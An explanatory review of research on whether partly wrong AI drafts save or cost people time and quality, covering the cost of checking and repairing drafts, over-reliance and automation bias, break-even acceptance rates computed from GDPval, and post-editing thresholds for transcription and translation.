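# When partially wrong AI output helps or harms the person using it

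## What it means for a flawed draft to help or harm

Much of what AI systems produce at work is right in most places and wrong in a few. A report may contain a false figure, a transcript may get a name wrong, or a code change may fail only on unusual input. Such output can save its user hours, but it can also take up more time than it saves or introduce mistakes into work that the person would have got right alone. Researchers in medicine, software engineering, economics and human-computer interaction have studied when each of these happens, but they have not all measured the same thing.

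In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) uses an invented example to ask which of two analysts saved more time. The task is to write a one-page brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from their published accounts. This takes 90 minutes by hand. An AI system writes the brief almost at once but gets two of the figures wrong. One analyst checks the page against the accounts, corrects both errors and hands the brief over after 34 minutes. The other reads the same page, likes it and hands it over after 6 minutes.

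The colleague saved more time, 84 minutes against 56. But the colleague's brief still contains two wrong figures, which will have to be dealt with by a manager, a client, or someone who has already used them to make a decision. Lijo describes the extra 28 minutes as borrowed, since how much trouble the errors cause will depend on who finds them.

A *draft* is any AI output that a person still has to check, edit or act on. A *defect* is a fault that would make the owner of the work send it back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation. An *escaped defect* is one still present when the person hands the work over. Both analysts received a draft with two defects; one let none escape and the other let both escape. The *from-scratch time* is how long the person needs to do the task without AI, here 90 minutes.

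The 28-minute difference between the two analysts consists of *checking work*, which is finding out whether a draft is right, and *repair work*, which is correcting the defects found. Suppose the careful analyst spent 20 minutes looking up the nine figures and 8 minutes correcting two of them. The repair time depends on the defects, but the analyst would have spent the 20 minutes checking even a perfect draft, because there was no way to know it was perfect without checking.

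Software testers have long kept accounts of this kind. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American board that certifies testers, divides the cost of quality into prevention, appraisal, internal failure and external failure. Checking a draft is appraisal, repairing it before handover is internal failure, and a defect that remains after handover is external failure. The colleague skipped the checking and repair and left someone else to deal with the external failure.

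### Measuring the finished work

Not checking would look better in a study that only timed the two analysts, while a study that only counted wrong figures would not show whether an analyst took three hours over the brief. Neither study would give an employer or the analysts enough information to decide whether to use the AI. Lijo calls subtracting one clock time from another the "stopwatch view" and contrasts it with a "ledger view", which compares two whole workflows, each followed until someone uses the result. Some of the time that appears saved in the stopwatch view is work that has moved from writing to reading, or from the author to the reader.

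We have to assess the finished work because the draft alone doesn't determine the outcome. The two analysts started from the same page and ended with different briefs. A benchmark score, which grades an AI system's unedited output on a fixed set of tasks, provides some information about the draft but little about what people will hand over after working on it. Time must also be measured through to the finished work, including the minutes spent writing instructions and waiting for a reply.

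People make mistakes without AI too, so telling whether AI helps or harms requires a comparison group that works without it. Suppose 10 of every 100 briefs written without AI contain a wrong figure. If analysts working from AI drafts hand over 6 briefs with a wrong figure in every 100, the AI has improved the work, even though its drafts were worse than anything the analysts would have written. If they hand over 25, the AI has made the work worse.

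Lijo turns this into a pair of numbers:

- time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)
- excess escaped defects = share of finished work with a defect when people use AI − the same share when they do not

If every brief went as the careful analyst's did, the time saved would be 62% and the excess would be minus 10 percentage points, because the share of briefs containing an error would fall from 10% to zero. If every brief went as the colleague's did, the time saved would be 93% and the excess would be plus 90 points.

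Lijo's way to count escaped defects is to have an independent auditor check the finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced each piece. If the auditor misses the same share of defects in both groups, the measured difference shrinks but keeps its direction. A bigger problem arises if the auditor is good at spotting the kinds of mistakes people make but poor at spotting the kinds AI makes, because this biases the comparison.

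Both numbers are averages, and an average gain can include considerable harm in individual cases. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had one group of clinicians diagnose written cases by themselves, then revise their answers after seeing an analysis from a system built on GPT-4. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Because the clinicians answered twice, the study could measure the change in quality in each case. Time saved is harder to measure because nobody can write the same brief afresh both with and without AI, so one of the two times is always a guess. Lijo reanalyzed the 246 tasks in Becker and colleagues' 2025 study of experienced programmers and found the data compatible with AI having saved time on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

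### Four possible results

Using AI can make work faster and better, faster and worse, slower and better, or slower and worse. Published figures collected by Lijo suggest that experiments with models from early 2025 or before have produced something like each result. In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on writing tasks, people with AI took 40% less time and earned grades 18% higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and an overview of how to prompt it took 30% less time than those without it, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and reasoned better. Becker and colleagues' programmers took 19% longer with AI. They also spent about five minutes more per task fixing work that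 reviewers had sent back, but chance could account for that difference, so "slower and worse" is only a tentative description.

A flawed draft helps when it makes the work faster and better, and harms when it makes the work slower and worse, whatever the stakes. When the results are mixed, the answer depends on how much a defect matters compared with time. The physicians reasoned better but took longer, which seems worthwhile for a serious illness. The consultants worked faster but gave more wrong answers, so whether they benefited depends on whether the time saved outweighs the harm from errors that nobody caught. The same is true of the colleague with the 6-minute brief. The careful analyst is faster and, if briefs written without AI contain the occasional mistake, probably better as well.

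The draft saved the colleague most of the morning, and if the client finds the errors and never mentions them, the colleague may keep believing that it did only good. A person's satisfaction with the tool is therefore a poor guide to which of the four results occurred. Those results describe the person's work, including its effects on others.

### Three comparisons that answer different questions

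Studies of people working with AI make at least three different comparisons, and readers can easily mistake the result of one for the result of another.

Comparing people who have AI with people who work alone shows whether having the AI leaves a person better off. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) calls such an improvement augmentation. Its meta-analysis pools results from 420 papers on generative AI and finds that having the AI improves performance by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by convention. The effects vary widely, and the average combines speed with accuracy and other measures of quality, so it does not show which of the four results a typical user gets.

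Comparing a person who has AI with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything, which matters to an employer or a hospital. In the analyst example, the AI alone is the unedited draft. The colleague handed over that draft unchanged and so added nothing, while the careful analyst added two corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues use a slightly stricter test, which they call synergy, comparing the person and AI together with whichever does better alone. In the smaller set of experiments that measured this, the pair did worse by 0.35 standard deviations.

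The two findings are compatible, and a single trial can show both. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between December 2024 and May 2025. On written cases, physicians with a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model by itself outscored the physicians using it by 11.5 points. The physicians' gain over conventional resources bears on whether they should use the model, and their shortfall against the model alone bears on whether they should edit its answers at all.

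The remaining comparison is between a person who has seen a wrong draft and the same person, or a similar one, who has seen a right one. It measures how much worse a person's work is when the draft is bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, makes this comparison. Physicians who received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9%, and physicians whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. This is good evidence that wrong suggestions do damage relative to right ones, but no evidence that the physicians would have done better without AI, because every physician in the trial had it. The unaided physicians in the other Pakistani trial scored far below 73.3%. The two trials may have differed in their cases and marking, so the difference between their scores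 can't be read as the effect of AI, but it is a reason to be careful about saying that the flawed suggestions harmed the physicians' work.

Comparing people's results with correct and incorrect drafts shows how much the drafts influence them. Working out whether the drafts help or harm also requires their results without AI and the share of drafts that are wrong. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with correct computer alerts, with incorrect ones and with none. The alerts came from older software, so the study is relevant here only for its design. The students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones. Each condition contained the same number of cases, so by a rough calculation, a system that mixed correct and incorrect alerts would have led to fewer errors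 than no alerts until about 40% of the cases had incorrect ones. This assumes that students would keep trusting the alerts just as much even as the alerts got worse, which is doubtful.

### Words for how people use a draft

*Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or redoing AI output that is right. A person using a partly wrong draft can make both mistakes, though not on the same figure. The colleague over-relied on two figures and was right to accept the other seven. An analyst who spotted one error, threw the draft away and started again would have under-relied on those seven. Reliance differs from trust because it is a behavior rather than an attitude. A person on a tight deadline can use a tool's output while distrusting the tool.

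The definition is open to dispute when a draft contains a wrong margin and the analyst would have arrived at the same wrong margin anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about this case. One common scheme counts it as over-reliance, while another, equally common, leaves it out because the AI changed nothing. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) counts people as over-reliant when they trust AI output that is worse than their own would have been. By that standard, someone who would have got three figures wrong is not over-reliant for accepting a draft with one wrong figure. An observer can apply the plainer definition without knowing what the person would have done alone, but over-reliance in that sense does not always mean harm.

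Some experiments measure only how far people move towards the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures, the "switch fraction" (how often people drop their own answer for the AI's) and the "weight of advice" (how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's). A high value on either can be good or bad, depending on whether the AI was right.

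*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* traces the idea to aviation research. Lyell and colleagues separate errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The term now appears in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of this tendency. Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance, because a rational person in a hurry, with little at stake, may accept a wrong draft without being biased.

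*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's judgment to shift toward a value or answer they have already seen. It can happen even when the person rejects what they saw. For example, if a draft forecasts 12% growth, an analyst who would have said 6% unprompted might reject the forecast as too high and write 9%. The draft has still raised the forecast in the brief. Everett and colleagues point to radiology studies that found such effects when readers saw the AI's reading before making their own.

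A person is *calibrated* when their estimate of how often the AI errs matches its actual error rate. An analyst who thinks one draft in a hundred has a wrong figure, when one in three does, will tend to check too little. Overestimating the error rate wastes time on drafts that were fine. Calibration helps a person decide how much to check but not where to look, so an analyst who knows that usually about two figures in nine are wrong still has to find out which ones.

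## The cost of checking and repairing a draft against doing the task from scratch

In the example of the company brief, the careful analyst finished early because checking nine figures and correcting two took much less time than writing the page. With a longer document or a worse draft, checking and correcting could have taken more time than writing. To predict whether a draft will save time, the analyst would need to estimate how long the AI takes to write it, how long a person takes to check it, how often drafts aren't good enough, and how long those drafts take to fix.

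At OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated most of these quantities for a wide range of office work in *GDPval*. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing, drew 1,320 tasks from their own jobs. Other professionals then compared unlabelled work by AI models and human experts. On a public subset of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to assess a model's draft. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes.

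### One draft, kept or thrown away

Suppose an expert asks for one draft, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. If it isn't, the expert throws it away and does the task by hand. On average this takes:

- expected time = model time + review time + (chance of rejection × from-scratch time)

Patwardhan and colleagues count a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to the human expert's work. GPT-5's drafts passed that test 39% of the time, which leaves a 61% chance of rejection. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Drafts from GPT-4o, an older model, passed only 12.5% of the time, which raises the expected time to 464 minutes. That is an hour longer than working by hand, or 0.87 times the speed.

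The two models' ranking would reverse if only drafting speed counted. GPT-4o wrote its drafts 327 times as fast as the experts did the tasks, and GPT-5 90 times as fast. But the difference is about three minutes per task, which hardly matters next to 109 minutes of review.

### The break-even acceptance rate

An expert who tries the model spends the model time and the review time on every task, and avoids the from-scratch time only when the draft is acceptable. Trying the model therefore saves time if the acceptance rate multiplied by the from-scratch time is greater than the model time plus the review time. Rearranging gives the acceptance rate at which the expert neither gains nor loses:

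- break-even acceptance rate = (model time + review time) ÷ from-scratch time

With these averages, the threshold in time is about 27% for GPT-4o and 28% for GPT-5. Review accounts for nearly all of it. The threshold in money is a little lower, about 24%, because the average review cost $86 in wages and the average task cost $361.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Break-even rate | Speed with one try | Speed with unlimited tries |
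|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 27.3% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 27.5% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 27.6% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The last column describes an expert who asks for a new draft after every rejection until one is acceptable. If each draft has the same chance of success, the expert must review 1 ÷ acceptance rate drafts on average. With GPT-4o that means eight drafts and about 882 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. With GPT-5 it means between two and three drafts and 291 minutes.

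The break-even rate is the same for this expert as for one who tries only once. With unlimited tries the expected time is (model time + review time) ÷ acceptance rate, and setting that equal to the from-scratch time gives the same threshold. It also holds for any number of tries in between, as rewriting the formula for *n* tries shows:

- time saved = (chance that at least one of *n* drafts is acceptable) × (from-scratch time − (model time + review time) ÷ acceptance rate)

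The second bracket is positive above the break-even rate and negative below it, regardless of the number of tries. More tries increase only the first bracket, so they enlarge an existing gain or loss. An expert who has just rejected a draft faces the same choice as at the start, with the whole task still to do. Trying another GPT-4o draft takes 110 minutes and has a one-in-eight chance of saving 404 minutes, an average saving of about 50 minutes. Each further attempt therefore adds about an hour to the task on average.

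Real retries differ from this in two ways. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their estimate is probably too hard on the models, because an expert can tell the model what was wrong and will review later drafts faster. But a failed draft is also evidence that the model can't do the task. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of the value AI produces per unit of energy, ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 several times on the same 220 tasks, without feedback between attempts. An AI judge found that the model matched or beat the expert on 128 tasks (58%) in one attempt. Two attempts had the same result on 78% of the tasks, compared with about half if success were a matter of luck. By a rough calculation, a new draft after a failed one succeeds about 27% of the time, which is no better than the break-even rate. So a model that is well worth trying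 once may not be worth trying again on the same task unless the expert changes the instructions.

### When a rejected draft can be repaired

Throwing away a nine-figure brief because two figures are wrong would be odd. Most people would correct the two figures. The *repair fraction*, *f*, is the repair cost as a share of the from-scratch time. It is 1 if the person has to start again and close to 0 if the fix is trivial. The careful analyst spent 8 minutes on repairs to a brief that takes 90 minutes to write, so *f* was about 0.09. The formula becomes:

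- expected time = model time + review time + (chance of rejection × *f* × from-scratch time)

Repairing rejected drafts instead of redoing the task makes a large difference for weak models. After waiting for a GPT-4o draft and reviewing it, an expert has 294 minutes left before the task takes longer than the 404 minutes needed by hand. Experts reject 87.5% of these drafts, so redoing the rejected ones completely would take 353.5 minutes on average (0.875 × 404). GPT-4o therefore saves time if repairs take less than 83% as long as starting again (294 ÷ 353.5). If they take half as long, the expert works 1.4 times as fast with GPT-4o and 1.7 times as fast with GPT-5.

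Even a model that never produced an acceptable draft would save time as long as *f* stayed below about 0.73. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool wastes time, unless we also know how bad the rejected drafts are.

Quick repair also makes retrying less attractive. An acceptable new draft saves only the repair time, so the acceptance rate needed to justify asking for one is the break-even rate divided by *f*. If repairing a GPT-5 draft takes half as long as redoing the task, asking for a new draft saves time only when the acceptance rate is above 56%. GPT-5's rate was 39%, so the expert should repair the existing draft.

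Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure repair times and calculated their published speedups with *f* set to 1. Lijo reworks their figures with *f* unknown and finds that GPT-5's one-try speedup could be anywhere from 1.12, if every rejected draft means starting again, to 3.56, if every repair is instant. *f* might exceed 1 for someone who struggles with a bad draft for an hour before giving up, so the speedup could fall below 1.12 if people don't stop in time. Narrowing the range would require measuring how long people spend editing drafts with different numbers of errors.

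Ratings of how serious GPT-5's failures were provide some indirect evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate the drafts that had been judged worse than the human expert's work. About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so were bad and unfit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which by subtraction accounts for nearly half. In the remaining 23%, the new raters thought the model's work was better than the expert's.

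Most of the drafts that the expert redoes from scratch under the formula were therefore usable as they stood. If an expert rejected only the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5's acceptance rate would be about 82% and the speedup about 2.2, even with *f* at 1. But some of the accepted work would be weaker than what the expert would have written, so part of the extra speed would come from accepting lower quality.

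### The ceiling that review sets

The upper figure of 3.56 doesn't depend on how good the model is. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed each one would spend 113.5 minutes per task, 4.5 getting the draft and 109 reviewing it. Doing the task from scratch takes 404 minutes, which is 3.56 times as long. Instant drafts would raise the figure only to 3.7. Lijo compares this ceiling to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole job.

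Time spent writing instructions lowers the ceiling further. The *GDPval* tasks came with full written instructions and reference files, and the formula leaves out the time needed to prepare them. If that took the expert 30 minutes, the ceiling would fall to 2.8. Shorter instructions would take less time to write, but GPT-5's work got worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find data in the files.

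The ceiling depends on how long a draft takes to check compared with how long the task takes to do. If checking takes 5% of the from-scratch time, a good enough model could make a person almost 20 times as fast. If checking an argument properly means working through the whole problem again, no model can save any time, however accurate it is. A person can always exceed the ceiling by checking less, as the colleague did with the 6-minute brief. The formula can't be used to decide how much checking is worth doing, because it treats review time as fixed.

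### How far to trust the averages

The 109 minutes are how long graders took the first time they saw each question, including reading the task and its files. Someone who does the task as part of their job would already know much of that material, and would not have to reread it all before redoing a rejected task. But a grader can prefer one report to another without checking every figure, while someone who has to sign the report may need longer. A 60-minute review would lower GPT-5's break-even rate to 16%, and a three-hour review would raise it to 46%, above the 39% that GPT-5 achieved.

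The formula also assumes that the expert keeps every draft that is good enough and rejects every one that is not. But the professional graders in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time, so two experts reviewing the same draft would often make different decisions. Wrongly rejecting a draft wastes several hours. The formula includes no penalty for wrongly accepting one, although that may be a much worse mistake. Lijo notes that nobody measured how many defects remain after review in this workflow, so we can't tell whether GPT-5, in making the work faster, also made it better or worse.

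Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. As a rough estimate, if 61% of GPT-5's drafts lose and 3% of those are catastrophic, about one draft in 55 is catastrophic. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these, and experts working alone never make such mistakes, one task in 550 would end badly. Saving 44 minutes on each of those 550 tasks would save about 400 hours in total. An uncaught mistake would therefore have to do harm equivalent to about 400 hours of work to cancel out the time saved, a threshold Lijo calls the *break-even defect cost*. Insulting a customer in a spreadsheet would probably do less harm than that, but a wrong diagnosis might do more.

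Some of the formula's simplifications understate the speedup from AI. For example, it leaves out the review that organizations usually give human work too. If work done by hand also needed a 109-minute review, GPT-5's one-try speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

Using overall averages probably overstates how much time AI saves. The models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so the tasks an expert must redo are disproportionately long. Suppose that half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, and that GPT-5's drafts are acceptable for 58% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speedup falls from 1.12 to 0.97, a slight slowdown. This split is invented, but it shows why a person deciding whether to ask for a draft needs the acceptance rate for that kind of task, not a benchmark average.

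### The same calculation with 2026 models

Newer models have much higher rates than GPT-5's 39%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, from December 2025, reports that GPT‑5.2 wins or ties against the human expert 70.9% of the time, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives win-or-tie rates for several models as of April. The December announcement lists GPT-5 at 38.8% on this measure, so the 39.0% in the original paper probably includes ties and the figures should be comparable. The table below applies the formula to the April rates, using the same 404 and 109 minutes and GPT-5's drafting time, with rejected drafts redone from scratch.

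| Model | Wins or ties | Speed with one try | Speed with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.09 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.22 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 3.02 |

All of these models are far above the break-even rate, and an expert using GPT-5.5 would finish in less than half the time. Drafting time makes only a modest difference. GLM 5.2 took about 23 minutes per task in the Stanford study, and if GPT-5.5 were that slow, its one-try speedup would be 2.1.

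Review takes 109 of the expected 174 minutes per task with GPT-5.5, compared with 109 of 360 with GPT-5. Making every GPT-5.5 draft acceptable would save another 61 minutes, and halving the review time would save 54. Models have improved since April, but the newer scores can't be used in the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports results on a variant called GDPval-AA as Elo ratings, which rank models against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 254 points implies that its work would beat GPT-5.5's about four times in five, but that is a poor guide to how often an expert would accept it. Even if experts accepted every draft, the speedup could not exceed 3.56 at GPT-5's drafting speed while review takes 109 minutes.

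Recorded working times suggest smaller time savings than those in the table. Zeinali and colleagues obtained two human versions of each of the 220 tasks, one by an expert working alone and one by an expert using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. The times for experts using AI include writing prompts, waiting, checking and correcting. With tasks weighted by their sectors' share of the economy, these experts took about 23% less time than those working alone, compared with the 52% reduction the formula predicts using Claude Opus 4.7's rate. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 5% more time to 46% less, and different people did the two versions.

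One likely reason for the gap is that the two studies have different from-scratch times. Experts reporting their own times to Patwardhan and colleagues gave a median of five hours per task, while the median for unaided work in the Stanford study's data was 2.3 hours. If the true average were half of 404 minutes and review still took 109 minutes, the break-even rate would double to 56% and the speedup with Claude Opus 4.7 would drop from 2.1 to 1.3, close to the recorded result. Shorter tasks would presumably also be quicker to review, so this can't be the whole explanation.

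The experts also seem to have used some of the time they saved to improve their work. GLM 5.2's output matched or beat their AI-assisted versions about half as often as their unaided ones. An expert who keeps improving an acceptable draft will take longer than the formula predicts, but the extra time isn't spent on checking and repair.

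## How many errors a draft can contain before editing is slower than starting over

Nobody timed the corrections in Patwardhan and colleagues' office tasks, so those tasks can't show when correcting a flawed draft becomes slower than doing the work from scratch. Researchers who study transcription and translation have timed corrections, often while varying or measuring the errors in the draft. They call correcting machine output *post-editing*.

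### Counting the errors in a transcript

Speech researchers usually measure a transcript's accuracy by its *word error rate*. This is the number of words that must be replaced, added or removed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version. Suppose a speaker says "the committee did not approve the new budget", which is eight words, and the software writes "the committee did approve a new budget today". Correcting this means adding "not", replacing "a" with "the" and removing "today". Three changes divided by eight words gives a word error rate of 37.5%. All three errors count equally, even though the missing "not" reverses the meaning and the wrong article hardly matters.

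### The 30% threshold

In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) looked for the error rate at which a machine transcript stops saving time. They recruited 160 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and divided them into ten groups to transcribe one-minute clips from TED talks. One group typed from scratch, and each of the other nine edited machine transcripts with a different error rate, from 15% to 55%. The researchers produced realistic mistakes by making the speech recognizer search less thoroughly for the best transcript, rather than by inserting errors by hand. Finished transcripts needed a word error rate below 10% to count.

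Editing was faster than typing when the machine transcript had a word error rate below about 30%, and slower above that. A second study, in which 16 people each worked at several error levels, gave about the same threshold.

Editing time rose until the error rate reached about 45% and then fell, because more people gave up on the machine's text. When the error rate was above 50%, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the transcript and retyped them, compared with 12.3% at lower error rates. Most people whose transcripts had error rates of 30% to 45% therefore kept editing when typing from scratch would have been quicker.

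They probably didn't notice partly because errors turn up one at a time and each looks quick to fix. In Gaur and colleagues' logs, workers began by correcting words in place, then typed new words without removing the old ones, and finally deleted what was left. By the time someone sees that little of the original will survive, they have already used much of their time. Misrecognized words also tend to sound like the right ones, so a bad transcript can look better than it is. In the second study, people who had worked on good transcripts were less willing to abandon poor ones. Nobody in the first study could compare the two methods, because each person either typed or edited.

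### Editing against retyping

A person who gives up on editing can still use the draft as a reference. *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) tested this with nine people, from skilled transcribers to online workers without higher education. They transcribed segments of TED talks, up to 15 words long, that the speech recognizer had marked as uncertain. They used three methods: editing the machine's text, typing into an empty box without seeing that text, and retyping, where the text appeared above an empty box and they had to type every word.

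People who typed without seeing the machine's transcript had a word error rate of 21.2%, worse than the unedited transcript's 17.6%, mostly because the online workers did badly. Editing the transcript lowered the rate to 13.1% and retyping it lowered the rate to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on segments where the machine's error rate was above 20–30%, retyping left fewer errors than editing. Sperber and colleagues had expected retyping to help people concentrate, because it makes them deal with each wrong word, which an editor can read past.

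Retyping was slower. Sperber and colleagues fitted a model of the time per word, which, apart from an extra second or so for words that the person got wrong, comes to:

- editing: 1.81 seconds + 3.90 seconds × share of words that need typing
- retyping: 0.56 seconds + 3.90 seconds

Editing has more fixed overhead than retyping because the person must check the text and move around in it. When 17.6% of the words need typing, editing takes about 2.5 seconds per word and retyping about 4.5. Editing stops being faster only when about 67% of the words need typing. At a 40% error rate, editing would still be faster than retyping but would leave more mistakes.

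The 67% is much higher than Gaur and colleagues' 30%, perhaps because they required a more accurate final transcript. Finding one's place also takes longer in a minute of text than in a 15-word segment.

San, Bartelds and colleagues (2022), in *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora*, found that a draft's error rate made little difference to how long it took to correct. They worked on recordings in which the last first-language speaker of Muruwari, an Australian Aboriginal language, explains Muruwari words in English. Transcribing the English in a half-hour recording took an average of 91.5 minutes by hand, 63 minutes from a draft with a 36% error rate, 55.5 minutes at 19% and 59.5 minutes at 14%. Each average comes from only two timings, so the small differences between the drafts mean little. Even the worst draft, whose error rate was above Gaur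 and colleagues' threshold, saved almost a third of the time. San and colleagues suggest that familiarity helped, because their four annotators had already spent nearly 40 hours correcting this speaker's English.

Thirty percent is therefore a rule of thumb for people who are new to the material and have to produce a fairly accurate text. An experienced transcriber can probably use a worse draft.

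### Post-editing machine translation

Early comparisons of post-editing with ordinary translation gave mixed results. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) describes an experiment from around 1990 in which post-editing took 7% less time on paper but 20% more on a computer screen. In a 2010 study at the software company Autodesk, translators completed 74% more text in the same time when post-editing, so the same text took about 43% less time. Post-editing lowered quality in some studies and raised it in others.

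Green and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles, some from scratch and some by editing Google Translate output from March 2012. Editing took less time in all three languages. It also produced better translations, according to online raters who compared them in pairs without being told how each was made. But the benefit varied between people, and six of the 16 German translators were faster on average when translating from scratch.

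The edited translations were significantly closer to the machine's wording than the translations written from scratch, although the translators did make changes. Staying close to the machine's wording did not make these encyclopedia sentences worse overall, but it might matter more in a novel, where style is part of what readers want. The translators also saw one sentence at a time and couldn't return to earlier ones, so the experiment couldn't test whether a whole edited document reads well.

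*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) provides evidence on how the quality of a language model's draft affects translation time. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Those working alone took 600.7 seconds per task, while those with a model took 413.8 seconds, or 31% less. The average grade was 4.71 out of 7 with a model and 4.51 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

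Stronger models helped translators more. Merali measured a model's strength by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it, and did not count the errors in the drafts. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by another 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. The time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase for translators who had been slow on a first task without AI, but by only 4.9% for those who had been fast. The fast translators may have gained less because they could already translate from scratch in close to the time needed to read and check a draft.

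Merali also estimates that a model with roughly a hundredth of the compute of the largest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), would save about 55% as much time. If so, even that much weaker model would be past the break-even point for an average translator on these texts.

Professional translators' opinions in *QE4PE* (2025) suggest that the kind of text matters too. Many thought post-editing was good for productivity and repetitive work, and one preferred it to translating from scratch when consistency was needed. Another complained that it produced unnatural results.

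### Why counting errors is not enough

In *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018) found that the error rate was a poor predictor of editing time. It would have been a good one if every error took about the same time to fix. The parliament's editors prepared automatic transcripts of 239 speeches for publication. The share of words that changed had a correlation of only 0.33 with editing time per word, so it accounted for about 11% of the variation.

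Their fitted line shows where much of the rest of the time went:

- editing time ÷ length of the speech = 2.56 + 0.03 × percentage of words changed

At the average of 24%, editing takes about 3.3 times as long as the speech. Editing a perfect transcript would still take 2.56 times as long as the speech, because the editors had to listen and read, and sometimes divided the text into paragraphs or looked up the bills that speakers mentioned. Editing transcripts typed by people took 2.66 times as long as the speech. Fong and colleagues calculate that the automatic transcripts would match those if editors had to change only 12.6% of the words. The 12.6% figure can't be compared with the 30% threshold, because here the alternative to the machine's draft was another person's draft.

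Part of the variation comes from the editors. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025), ten people corrected machine transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali, at average speeds from 21 to 66 segments an hour. When one person does all the editing, the error rate may be a better guide to correction time. *Halving transcription time* (Sponholz, Weilinghoff and Schopf, 2025) reports how long a doctoral student took to correct the transcripts of 12 German interviews. The correlation between error rate and correction time, calculated from its figures, is about 0.7. Even so, an interview with an error rate of 18.7% took 1.7 hours of work per hour of recording, while one with an error rate of 19.2% took 3.0 hours.

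Errors also differ in how much work they take to fix. In one of these interviews, the software heard "Barrieren" (barriers) as "Bayern" (Bavaria), which anyone who notices it can fix by changing one word. When interviewees repeated what someone else had said, the software sometimes split the quotation off and used the wrong pronouns. Correcting a pronoun also means changing one word, but the student might have to replay the whole passage to find out who was speaking.

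Green and colleagues give a French example that contains both kinds of error. Google Translate translated the "train" in "train of thought" as a railway train, which a translator could fix immediately. It also began the sentence with a singular pronoun that should have been plural. To notice this, the translator had to know what the pronoun referred to in the previous sentence, and to correct it, they had to change the verb too.

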